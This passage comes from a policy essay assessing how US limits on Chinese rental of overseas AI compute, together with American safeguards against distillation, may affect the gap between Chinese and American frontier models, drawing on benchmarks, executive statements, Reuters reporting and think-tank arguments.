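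Published measurements compare different models and skills. The UK's AI Security Institute studied the leading Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download, NDTV reported. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used tests by the research group METR that rate a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a human. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and has also studied cybersecurity separately.

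| Measurement | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese downloadable models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | All downloadable models and closed models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 from Zhipu and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

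Public release dates probably make the gap look smaller than it is. American companies often hold their strongest models back for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead.

All of these measurements predate the November rule, so they can't show its effect. Repeating them every month would still be a poor test, because the gap Epoch AI measures has varied by ten months, while the calculation above suggests that a well-enforced rule would add about two. An ordinary run of good or bad releases could completely hide an effect of that size.

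In a late November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. In September the best downloadable model had trailed by only three points. The wider gap doesn't show what the rule gained, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between and both models came out before the rule took effect. The Tom's Hardware article also suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, but that was a projection.

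### Early signs since November

The best-sourced reports come from executives who spoke publicly. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that the company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. Executives have some reason to be careful because investors may sue over misleading statements, but they could also blame a chip shortage for a model that would have been late anyway.

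The rule is not the only cause of Tencent's trouble, because Oracle had cancelled its lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent before BIS issued the rule. If Tencent was already using the chips, the cancellation removed about 8 per cent of the frontier compute Chinese firms were renting, assuming the chips were H100s, or almost a fifth, assuming they were B200s. In ChinaTalk's model, a loss of that size means one or two months of delay, which Washington got through informal pressure on one American company.

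The reports about Zhipu and Moonshot rest on unnamed sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, two people told Reuters that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was behind schedule on its flagship GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One of them said that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

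The rule was only a week old when Reuters published its report, so it explains any further delay better than it explains the missed date, which some coverage blamed on lost access to chips. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, compared with the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model three or four times its size.

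Moonshot seems more exposed because it prefers to rent abroad. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all overseas access. That person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027, a year after K3. A complete loss is harsher than any case in the table, and Moonshot is trying to avoid it. Another person familiar with the matter said the company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

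Spare capacity in Asia would be the most direct sign that Chinese firms are using fewer rented chips. Tom's Hardware attributes its report of spare capacity to Bloomberg and names no operators. Idle chips in November do not show that customers have left permanently, since operators may be waiting to learn who will get a licence before the February deadline.

New supply to the region has also slowed. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This could reduce future rentals to Chinese firms, but it also affects everyone else who rents there.

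Chinese firms are already looking for ways round the rule. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, industry insiders, again unnamed, said laboratories were exploring the use of data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious Chinese ties, but that large enough clusters would be hard to find. Guo Shan of the Chinese consultancy Hutong Research thinks middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". If Nishball is right, the outcome will be closer to the 60 or 90 per cent case than to the 30 per cent case.

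A tighter limit may mainly hurt small companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and their other businesses can fund new ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and depend on new models to attract investors. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, called stalling "an existential risk" for such companies. A limit could therefore reduce the number of Chinese laboratories near the frontier without slowing the strongest ones much, and an average delay would not show this.

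### Separating the effects of chip limits and distillation safeguards

American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn that BIS restricted rentals. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the Institute for Progress is right about how much distillation helps, lasting safeguards could add more to the American lead than ending every rental.

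They may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them, and a model's code and actions remain visible even when the company hides the model's reasoning. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3.

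If the gap widens in 2027, supporters of chip limits will be tempted to credit the limits, though safeguards against distillation could also be a cause. In Lin's Voice of America report, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested a way to tell the two apart. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, when developers refine a finished model for particular tasks, so safeguards should first slow the small updates between major releases. Rented compute matters most for the enormous pre-training runs behind flagship models, so the effect of the rule should appear later and in the flagships.

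Comparing Chinese developers is another test. Paul Triolo, the analyst who opposes a total ban, told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers, who combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. All of them face the distillation safeguards, so if Moonshot and Alibaba release their next flagship models much later than their rivals, the likely reason is lost access to rented chips. With so few companies, one failed training run could make the comparison misleading.

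DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may provide the most informative result. DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Chan says the benchmark from now on will be models trained entirely on domestic chips. A strong V5 would show that a Chinese laboratory can do without rented Nvidia hardware, but not that Huawei can make enough chips for all Chinese laboratories. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

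Trade data can show the effect on a single route sooner than new models can. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent fairly soon after Malaysia began to require export permits. But Epoch AI estimates that total smuggled computing power tripled in 2025, so some of the trade may just have moved to other routes.

BIS knows more than any outside analyst about the rule's reach. It will know how much computing power it has licensed and how much suppliers have reported under the exemption for recommendation software. If it published those totals after the February deadline, leakage would be the main unknown left in ChinaTalk's estimate. It could also announce in advance how much rented compute it intends to stop, since without a target officials can describe any result as success.

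### Whether algorithms and adoption matter more than chips

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that this whole effort is aimed at the wrong thing. It gives three reasons: smuggling undermines the controls, developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms instead of more computing power, and countries now gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from having the best model.

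Leakage reduces the gain but does not remove it, as the table of cases shows. A rule that stopped only 30 per cent of rentals would still delay Chinese compute by about three months.

The point about algorithms is stronger. If the American laboratories have 16 times as much compute and lead by only half a year, extra compute gives a smaller advantage than many supporters of export controls suppose. Better methods also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

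Epoch AI still doubts that such borrowing can make up for a large shortage of compute. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so they have at least as good a chance of finding the next efficient method. They can also copy Chinese methods as easily as Chinese laboratories copy theirs. A better algorithm makes every chip more productive, which helps the side with more chips.

Later evidence also weakens Chatham House's main example, which credits DeepSeek's success to careful use of memory and artificial training data rather than to the most advanced chips. DePue's fingerprinting has since linked both of the DeepSeek-V4 models he examined to Blackwells, which the company could only have rented or smuggled. DeepSeek's engineers are evidently very efficient, but they still wanted the best Nvidia hardware.

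Chip controls do least to address the part of the objection about adoption. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how Chinese manufacturers deploy open models in factories, collect data from them and use the data to improve their systems. Because these models need less and less compute, the paper concludes that even successful controls on training may not stop China from building advantages in its physical economy.

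Supporters of tight limits can reply that mass adoption also takes chips. In Corvino's calculation for ChinaTalk, answering users' requests took more than three-quarters of the chips China needed. That reply applies to chatbots and coding assistants, which run large models for millions of people, but much less to a small model that inspects parts on an assembly line.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian questions whether such advantages should count when judging the lead. Qian argues that many of the strengths people cite are not critical to frontier progress, and that observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. This argument is persuasive if Washington wants time to make the most powerful models safe, since factory robots do not shorten that time. But it is irrelevant to anyone worried about industrial competition, who should expect little from a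 ban on rentals.

Chatham House wants to keep controls and add layers to them, including limits on who can query advanced models and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. Since the piece came out in April, American companies and BIS have moved partway in that direction, the companies by blocking distillation and BIS by making suppliers investigate a data centre's customers. Chatham House also warned that such layers leave gaps if countries adopt them alone. Washington wrote the November rule by itself, and two weeks later Malaysia was still asking it for a list of chip buyers.
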